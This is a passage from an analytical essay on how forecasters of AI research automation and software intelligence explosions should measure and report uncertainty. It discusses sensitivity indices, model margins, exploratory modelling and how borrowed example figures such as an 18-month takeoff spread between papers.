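The last two columns show an interaction, because uncertainty about how much AI can do today changes the result by about seven months in the top row and almost two years in the bottom row.

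In the full model, the pace changes as research speeds up and the growth of computing power slows. Its median date for 99% automation is in 2032, though Kwa's note gives both mid-2032 and late 2032, and he puts little weight on the exact date. To see which inputs affect the result most, he plotted the median date against each input while drawing the others at random, which is better than holding them at their central values. The date depended mainly on 1/v and β, and the other inputs had modest effects.

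Dates of 2036 or later are less unusual in Kwa's model than his conclusion suggests. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it, and argued that a later date would need both a high 1/v and a high β. But he also says that a 1/v above 3.6 is enough to push the median to 2036, and his range extends to 4.2. If the distribution peaks in the middle of that range, about one draw in ten is above 3.6. With the range preferred by another researcher, David Rein, about one draw in six is.

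The simpler model is much easier to understand, and Kwa chose mostly cautious assumptions for it. It leaves out accelerating growth in the time horizon, full automation, and the superhuman research taste that produces the fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Model. But its formula for combining labour and computing power leads to earlier dates than the AI Futures Model's formula does, so we can't treat 2032 as the latest plausible date.

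Removing a troublesome coefficient also doesn't remove the uncertainty it represented. Kwa replaced a question about the time horizon with one about how quickly research becomes automated as AI improves. Forecasters may find the new question easier to answer once they have good measurements of how much AI speeds up researchers. In February 2026 they mostly lacked those measurements, and Kwa described his ranges as "basically educated guesses" taken from other models and from asking around.

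### Two conditions for an explosion

In Tadepalli's model, a software intelligence explosion requires both capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power) to improve quickly enough.

If only efficiency improves, AI does a vast amount of work on its own tasks, and everyone waits for the humans to finish the rest. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so the AI workforce doesn't grow. The conditions for an explosion are:

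g_E / g_R > 1 and k s g_H / ((1 − σ) g_R) > 1

The left-hand condition is about efficiency and resembles the familiar r > 1. It compares the growth of efficiency, g_E, with the growth of research staff, g_R. The right-hand condition is about capability. It uses only the share s of growth in METR's time horizon, g_H, that comes from better software rather than more computing power. The number k converts a longer time horizon into a larger share of automated work. At k's central value of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work humans still have to do. σ measures how well extra work on some tasks can make up for too little on others. Kwa's assumption corresponds to a σ of zero. With 90% of tasks automated and unlimited AI labour, research effort could then rise tenfold at most, whereas Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 allows a rise of more than 360-fold.

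The table lists the six inputs and their first-order Sobol indices. The growth rates are continuous, so 0.92 means about 2.5-fold a year.

| Input | Central value | Range | First-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency, g_E | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 0.45 |
| Growth of research staff, g_R | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 0.11 |
| Tasks and time horizon, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 0.02 |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 0.02 |
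| Software's share of horizon growth, s | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 0.01 |
| Growth of the time horizon, g_H | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | 0.00 |

At the central values, the efficiency ratio is 1.07, barely above the threshold, and the capability ratio is about 3.5. Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times. The efficiency condition held in 56% of the draws and the capability condition in 85%. Both held in 49% of the draws, and those draws resulted in an explosion.

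### Where the doubt comes from

Learning only the growth of efficiency would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs. Learning the other five inputs, but not efficiency, would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interaction between efficiency and the other five, so we could remove it only by learning both. The total-order index for efficiency includes this interaction, so it is 1 − 0.24 = 0.76.

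The interaction arises because the other inputs matter only when efficiency grows quickly enough. In the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, an explosion never occurred, whatever values the other inputs took. In the fastest fifth, an explosion occurred in 85% of draws, and the other inputs determined which ones.

For a yes-or-no outcome, we can convert a share of variance into a change in the forecast, which is easier to picture. The variance here is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25. Learning the true growth of efficiency would remove 45% of it, which means the forecast would typically move about 34 percentage points up or down from 49%. That is a strong reason to collect better data on efficiency, and Tadepalli considers this finding more important than the 49% forecast.

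A badly measured input may have a low index because it hardly affects the answer. The value of k comes from only 15 tasks that take people longer than four hours, and it would have been 0.52 instead of 1.31 if Tadepalli had used all tasks longer than one hour. Its index is still only 0.02, because capability is usually well above the level needed. But k would matter much more than its index suggests if new data showed that efficiency was growing fast, because capability would then be the main remaining obstacle.

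Tadepalli also concludes that a regulator who wanted to prevent an explosion could limit the growth of efficiency. At the central estimate, cutting the efficiency ratio by about 6% would be enough. But the 95% range for that ratio runs from 0.45 to 2.52. No cut is needed at the bottom of the range and a 60% cut is needed at the top, so the argument for monitoring efficiency is much stronger than the argument for any particular cap.

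### Why 49% is not a probability

Tadepalli warns that 49% is the share of draws that produce an explosion, not the probability of one. The ranges are meant to cover the published evidence, and evidence this noisy "cannot support a precise probability".

The input with the largest index shows why. Tadepalli combined four estimates of efficiency growth: 1.17 from the falling price of running AI models with public weights, 0.99 from the training of language models, 0.92 from computer vision, and 0.09 from Gundlach and colleagues' count of improvements that don't depend on scale. Tadepalli gave the price estimate half of the weight because it is the closest to the quantity used in the model, and gave the other three a sixth each. Those weights are sensible, but others would be defensible. The table keeps Tadepalli's method and changes only the weights.

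| Weights | Growth of efficiency | Efficiency ratio | Draws in which the efficiency condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four estimates equal | 0.79 | 0.92 | 42% |
| Tadepalli's weights | 0.92 | 1.07 | 56% |
| Tadepalli's weights without the lowest estimate | 1.08 | 1.26 | 70% |
| Price estimate only | 1.17 | 1.36 | 74% |

None of these rows uses new data. An explosion requires both conditions, so its share of draws can't be higher than the figure in the last column. Equal weights alone would therefore have lowered the headline result from 49% to 42% or less.

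### Ranges that somebody had to choose

Sobol indices depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs as much as on the equations. Narrowing an input's range lowers its index, and an input with a single fixed value has an index of zero however little anyone knows about it. Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may be tempted to adjust their ranges until the output looks useful, because an honest analysis can produce a spread too wide to support any decision. They recommend checking whether anyone has inflated or deflated the ranges, and want modellers to be frank about where the ranges came from, as Kwa and Tadepalli both are.

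Kwa's note gives ranges for some inputs but only single figures for others, including the growth of computing power and the current pace of software progress, which he puts at fivefold a year. He calls the measurement of algorithmic progress one of the two main uncertainties about timelines, so a range would have been useful there. Tadepalli's central value for a similar quantity is 2.5-fold a year. The definitions differ somewhat, but using 2.5 instead of 5 in the simple calculation above, with 1/v at 2.85 and AI able to do 37.5% of the tasks today, delays 99% automation by about two years.

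Holding one input fixed can also make another look unimportant. Kwa found that the relative weight of labour and computing power hardly affected the forecast date, and attributed this to the fast growth of both. If the supply of chips stopped growing, that weight could matter a great deal.

### Inputs that move together

Both models draw their inputs independently, and *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* lists independence as a requirement for Sobol indices. Tadepalli assumes independence because the estimates come from unrelated data. This makes shared measurement errors less likely, but the quantities themselves may still be correlated. If companies that hire faster also improve efficiency faster, some of the drawn combinations are unrealistic. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two growth rates, the 95% range for the efficiency ratio would shrink from 0.45–2.52 to roughly 0.5–2.1.

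In Kwa's model, independent draws can contradict what we know about the past. Suppose a draw has AI doing 50% of research tasks in January 2026, with 1/v at 4.2. Both values are within his ranges. A 1/v that high makes automation rise slowly, both before and after 2026. Running the curve backwards at 13-fold growth a year gives 35% automation in January 2025 and 23% in January 2024, but Kwa writes that automation was minimal before 2025. Discarding draws like this would remove some of the slowest cases, though mostly those that start with a lot of automation.

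### What no index can cover

Sobol indices apply to one output at a time, and an input that hardly affects the date of automation may strongly affect what happens afterwards. The output also needs a finite variance. In Li and colleagues' calculation with an uncertain r, the average wait for a singularity was infinite, so there would be no finite variance to divide among the inputs. Tadepalli avoids this problem by asking whether an explosion happens instead of when.

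Chance also needs separate treatment. Repeated runs of the pathogen model with the same inputs give different results, so the researchers average them before calculating the indices, which then describe only the average result. If a forecaster did the same with Li and colleagues' model of random improvements, the indices would not show how much the date of the singularity varies by chance. When each improvement is a doubling, that date has a 90% range of 10 to 32 months even if every input is known exactly.

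The main limit is that the indices describe only the equations the analyst ran. Saltelli and colleagues quote a warning that such an analysis measures a parameter's sensitivity in the equation, not in nature, and is meaningless if the model represents reality poorly. Kwa's simulations can't show how much superhuman research taste matters, because his model doesn't include it. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. If experiments turn out to be the bottleneck, even perfect data on the input with the largest index wouldn't tell us whether an explosion will happen.

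## How should doubt about the model itself be reported?

A forecaster who suspects that an equation omits something important, such as the computing power that experiments need, still has to decide what to publish. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Kokotajlo wrote that disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about parameter values. Forecasters in other fields report such doubt in several ways, each of which has a weakness.

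### Several models side by side

Climate scientists compare dozens of models from different research groups and publish the spread of results. How much it means when models agree depends on whether their errors are independent. If n models each have a typical error of e, and the correlation between any two errors is c, the typical error of their average is:

e√(c + (1 − c)/n)

Suppose three models each give a date that is typically off by three years. If their errors are independent, the average is typically off by 1.7 years. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the average is typically off by 2.8 years, and adding a hundred more models of the same kind would only reduce that to 2.7.

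Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI. They think this consistency strengthens the signal, but warn that all the methods have serious limitations. The methods' errors are probably also correlated, since researchers, traders and modellers all watched the same products come out and often read each other's forecasts.

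In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts, three ways of dating the Automated Coder gave similar answers, which the project called "a somewhat encouraging sign" of robustness. But each method sets only one number, the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. The same large model then calculates when companies will reach it.

Suppose each method implies that the Automated Coder is 21 months away at today's pace. If a chip shortage halves the pace after a year, the last nine months of progress take eighteen, and all three dates slip by nine months. Because a badly wrong guess about the time horizon would probably have clashed with the revenue method, the agreement is some evidence about the effective compute required, but none about how the pace will change. Halstead also pointed out that nobody had updated the model's projections of computing power and staff since December.

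Kokotajlo counted it as further support that the world's pace relative to the *AI 2027* scenario also pointed to mid-2027 or early 2028. But he was the scenario's lead author, so this comparison doesn't test his judgement independently either. Within three months, METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research had surprised the whole team.

### A margin for model error

A forecaster can also add uncertainty to a model's range by hand. In its 2013 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a range for warming late this century that covered the middle 90% of its models' results. For the highest emissions scenario, this was 2.6 to 4.8°C. The IPCC called the range only "likely", which it defines as a chance of at least 66%. It therefore allowed up to a one-in-three chance that the true figure would fall outside the range, instead of one in ten.

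Lifland made a similar adjustment in December 2025. His simulations gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved the median to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His main reasons were unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data, which the model didn't represent separately.

He justified the margin partly by the record of his previous one. In April 2025 his earlier model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he published 2030, and by December 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He wanted a smaller margin this time because his team had tested the new model better. It was smaller relative to the wait each model forecast. The first margin lengthened that wait by about 40%, if we read "2030" as the middle of that year, and the second by about a third.

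However, Lifland had judged the first margin against his own later forecast, not an outcome. By April 2026 his median for the Automated Coder was mid-2030, slightly earlier than the unadjusted result, which he had shifted to a later date four months before. In November he expected an even more advanced milestone in 2027. If the November forecast is right, both margins made his forecasts less accurate.

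Lifland moved his median in only one direction, although unknown mistakes can make a model too slow as well as too fast. Kokotajlo kept his median and widened his range on both sides, giving a 9% chance that "things going crazy" would come by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AI would still fall short of human level in 2050. Widening the range on both sides seems the better default when a forecaster doesn't know which way the model is wrong.

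A margin is easier to dispute if the forecaster shows its parts. In August 2026 the model gave Halstead a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He felt this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. He could have reached the same numbers by assuming a 20% chance that the model was useless, and that in that case the chances were 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035:

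0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

Readers could then argue about how likely the model is to fail separately from what they would believe if it did.

Halstead was more explicit about takeoff. He set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a random quarter of his simulated runs, in case research involves slow steps that nobody has thought of. He had a precedent, since the model had until recently left out the time it takes to retrain an AI with new methods.

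The main objection to a margin is that forecasters can make it any size they like. They can answer this by publishing results with and without the margin and scoring both against events that happen within months, such as measured speed-ups. Nobody can test the move from 2062 to 2085 that way, but few decisions depend on it.

### Mapping assumptions to outcomes

Steve Bankes, a researcher at RAND, proposed a more radical change in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993). He distinguished between models that combine established facts into a substitute for the real system and models that only work out what a set of assumptions implies. He argued that when people don't know enough to build a trustworthy substitute, they should run the model under many sets of assumptions and study the pattern of results.

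*Informing and Calibrating a Multiresolution Exploratory Analysis Model with High Resolution Simulation* (Davis, Bigelow and McEver, 2000) applied this idea to a puzzle about long-range missiles. In simulations for a 1996 study, each missile destroyed about three vehicles of an invading army. In 1998 simulations, the same type of missile destroyed a fifth to a tenth as many. An average of the two results would have been wrong for both cases.

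They built a small model to explain the difference. In it, an officer fires at a clearing, and the missile has to arrive while vehicles are crossing. In the 1998 study, the armoured vehicles moved at 76 kilometres an hour, so a missile that arrived a minute early or late missed its target group by more than a kilometre. The vehicles were also about 350 metres apart, compared with 50 to 100 metres in 1996, so a kilometre of open road held about three of them instead of ten or more. The missile's effectiveness varied about a hundredfold depending on such conditions. That relationship is more useful to a planner than a single figure for kills per missile.

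Planners can then look for a policy that works tolerably well across the map. Davis, Bigelow and McEver (1999), in *Analytical Methods for Studies and Experiments on "Transforming the Force"*, wanted military planners to put high confidence of success under a wide range of assumptions ahead of the lowest cost under standard ones. They also told planners to include favourable possibilities, such as an enemy that fights badly. Forecasters before the 1991 Gulf War had mostly left these out.

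Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes developed the approach into robust decision making in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts run several plans through thousands of possible futures and record each plan's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best plan for that future. They then find the futures in which a promising plan fails and try to improve the plan. In the book's main example, on economic growth and pollution, the three favoured policies that set near-term goals but relax them if the cost proves too high.

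In a simple example with invented numbers, training inspectors for AI companies takes a year and costs 1 unit, and having no inspectors ready during a takeoff causes a loss of 10 units.

| Plan | Takeoff lasts under a year | Takeoff lasts longer | No takeoff for decades | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train inspectors now | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait for an Automated Coder | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

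The table shows, without using probabilities, that training inspectors now is never much worse than the alternative. Leaving out probabilities is also the method's weakness. When an analyst judges plans by their largest regret, the recommendation depends on the most extreme future, so adding one far-fetched disaster can change it. Someone still has to decide which futures are too unlikely to include.

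Governments also use a simpler version, with a few futures chosen by hand. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* presents five scenarios for testing policies, each combining uncertainties such as how fast AI improves and how many companies lead its development. It leaves out any British policy response, for the same reason that a forecaster might assume no slowdown. Five scenarios are much easier to discuss than thousands of runs, but they may not include the combination that would make a policy fail.

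### Standards of candour

The economist Charles Manski calls unsupported precision in policy advice "incredible certitude". One of his examples is the official estimate, given without a range, that the 2010 American health care reform would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Manski recommends that analysts first report what follows from weak assumptions, then show how each stronger assumption narrows the answer.

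For takeoff, an analyst might start with the claim that ten times the research labour speeds up software research even if the number of chips stays fixed. To say that the speed-up is about threefold, the analyst has to assume a formula for combining labour and chips, and to give a date for a tenfold speed-up, they also need values for λ and β. Readers can stop at the last assumption they believe, but the most credible claims are often too weak to settle anything.

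In *Escape from Model-Land* (2019), Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith use "model-land" to mean the world in which a model's assumptions are true. They warn against applying a probability calculated there to the real world without a reason to think it holds. Weather forecasters can provide that reason by checking thousands of predictions against the weather. Where such checks are impossible, experts have to judge how the model might fail and how likely a big surprise is. Takeoff forecasters mostly have to rely on this kind of judgement, and the experts they would ask are often the people who built the models.

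Saltelli and many colleagues published a manifesto in *Nature* in 2020, during the arguments over Covid-19 models. They urged modellers to be open about assumptions, unknowns and the interests that shape a model, and to avoid complexity that only makes a model look more accurate. They also praised experts willing to tell a politician that a question has no numerical answer.

Under the IPCC's rules, scientists report likelihood and confidence separately. Likelihood is the chance of an outcome, while confidence depends on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. By this standard, a fair coin is "about as likely as not" to land heads, with very high confidence. Tadepalli's 49% for a software intelligence explosion would get the same likelihood but low confidence, a difference the percentage alone doesn't show.

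Readers can also misunderstand words for probability. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found in 2009 that many readers took the IPCC's "very likely" to mean much less than the official minimum of 90%. Forecasters can reduce this problem by printing the number next to the word.

### How an example became an input

Even a careful caveat can be lost when another researcher uses the figure it qualifies. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) illustrates how a government might limit risk from AI. The project was "highly uncertain" about the speed of takeoff, but supposed "for the sake of example" that getting from an Automated Coder to AI that surpasses top experts at nearly everything would take 1.5 years at full speed. It also supposed a 75% chance of an AI takeover, which regulation could cut to around 40%.

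Three months later, Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) used all three figures in a model of an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. In describing the model, Gan writes that the takeoff period "takes 18 months" and cites the AI Futures Project. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), contains the same sentence. A reader who saw only that sentence would reasonably assume that 18 months was an estimate. Gan also converted the "around 40%" into a coefficient of 0.086116, chosen to reproduce 40% exactly.

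In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheats could catch up. Deterring cheating therefore takes more and more monitoring, which eventually costs more than one of the countries gains from the agreement. Gan calculates that this happens after month 18.9, a figure given to the nearest tenth of a month, or about three days.

Gan acknowledges all this elsewhere in the paper, describing the inputs as a scenario rather than as estimates. The abstract presents month 18.9 as the result of an example. When an appendix repeats the calculation with a 36-month takeoff, the date moves only to month 19.1, so the borrowed 18-month figure hardly affects the headline result.

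Other assumptions affect the date much more. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, but if the cost doubles, no agreement works even at the start. If the leading country would win 60% of the control in a renewed race instead of half, the date is month 2.9. The length of takeoff matters more for the chance of a catastrophe at any point during takeoff. If both countries pause for 24 months, that chance is 6.7% with the 18-month takeoff and 26.1% with the 36-month one.

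Gan calls 36 months a slow case, but the paper also reports that the AI Futures Project's forecasters put their 90th percentiles for this period between 3.6 and 15.5 years. Each of them therefore gave at least a 10% chance to a takeoff longer than 36 months.

Subtracting published median dates to avoid the borrowed figure could be a worse mistake. In his AXRP interview, Lifland said that his median dates for the same two milestones were about three years apart, but that his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. When distributions have long tails, the gap between two medians can differ greatly from the median gap. Suppose two steps are each equally likely to take 1, 2 or 9 years. The median for each step is 2 years, but the median for both together is 10, so subtracting suggests a median of 8 years for the second step instead of 2.

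Lifland also recalled that journalists had attributed his numbers on the model's website to Kokotajlo, even though a label next to the graphs named Lifland. A caveat is safest in the same sentence as the number, because people copy that sentence.

### A worked report

Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times as fast as today 17 months after AI takes over all AI research. The table shows what a fuller report of this figure could look like, with each row changing one part of their calculation.

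| Assumption | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| Standard equation, with three meanings of "software doubles in 4.5 months" | 10, 15 or 17 months |
| More duplicated effort (λ of 1 or 0.3 instead of 1.4) | 23 months or 6 years |
| AI researchers benefit from each improvement three months later | About 3 years |
| Returns fall steadily towards a ceiling ten orders of magnitude away | Never; progress peaks at four to five times today's pace |
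| Experiments need chips, and labour is a poor substitute (σ of 0.71) | Never; research speeds up less than sixfold |

The top row comes from Li and colleagues. They also give a third reading of "doubling time", under which progress becomes infinite after 11.5 months instead of 16.7 or 19. In the standard equation, progress is ten times as fast as at the start once nine-tenths of the time to infinity has passed. Li and colleagues present their numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. The three-year figure is a new calculation that uses their equation for delayed feedback and assumes that software was already improving at its recent pace.

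A short report might then read as follows:

> If AI takes over all AI research while the number of chips stays fixed and nobody slows the work down, progress could become ten times as fast within about one to six years. It may also never become that fast. Confidence in any narrower range is low.

The report should add that whether progress accelerates depends most on r, the returns to software research, and that how soon it accelerates depends most on λ and any delays. If r is below 1, progress slows down in every row. The report should also say that all the estimates of r come from years when people did the research, and that past data can't be used to choose between these equations.

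Finally, the forecaster should list the findings that would change the report. If companies gave some researchers less computing power and those researchers discovered nearly as much, the bottom row would become less plausible. If companies learned to retrain their models within weeks, the three-year figure would fall towards 15 months. The forecaster could also give each row a probability, as long as readers can see that these are judgements.

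### Are wide ranges useless?

A minister might object to a forecast of "one to six years, or never". President Lyndon Johnson is said to have told an economist that ranges were for cattle and that he wanted a number.

But many decisions depend only on whether a probability is above some threshold. With the invented costs above, training inspectors now is cheaper on average if the chance of a takeoff lasting under a year is above 10%. Lifland's simulations put that chance at 26%, which he raised to 30%, and either figure favours training them now. Now suppose another precaution costs 1 unit and saves 3.5 units, but only if takeoff lasts under a year. Taking it is cheaper on average if that chance is above about 29%, so the choice would depend on an adjustment Lifland made by judgement. The minister would need to know that, and couldn't learn it from a single number.

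Governments can also prepare without agreeing on a date. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners develop responses to an attack on Taiwan without first settling how likely it is. They suggest setting triggers in advance for rethinking any assumption of slow progress, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or doing more than half of AI research. On METR's latest trend, AI would reach tasks of two to four working weeks between about March and July 2027, though with only a 50% chance of success on each. A government could start deciding now how it would respond if a trigger is met.

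Some decisions can't wait for a trigger, and sometimes the threshold lies well inside the range of estimates. In 1989, NATO ministers had estimates ranging from 15 to 45 divisions for the smallest force that could hold the line. That range would have been enough for a minister choosing between 50 and 60 divisions, because both were above every estimate. A minister choosing between 20 and 40 would have learned that the studies couldn't settle the question, and could have asked why their estimates differed before cutting anything.
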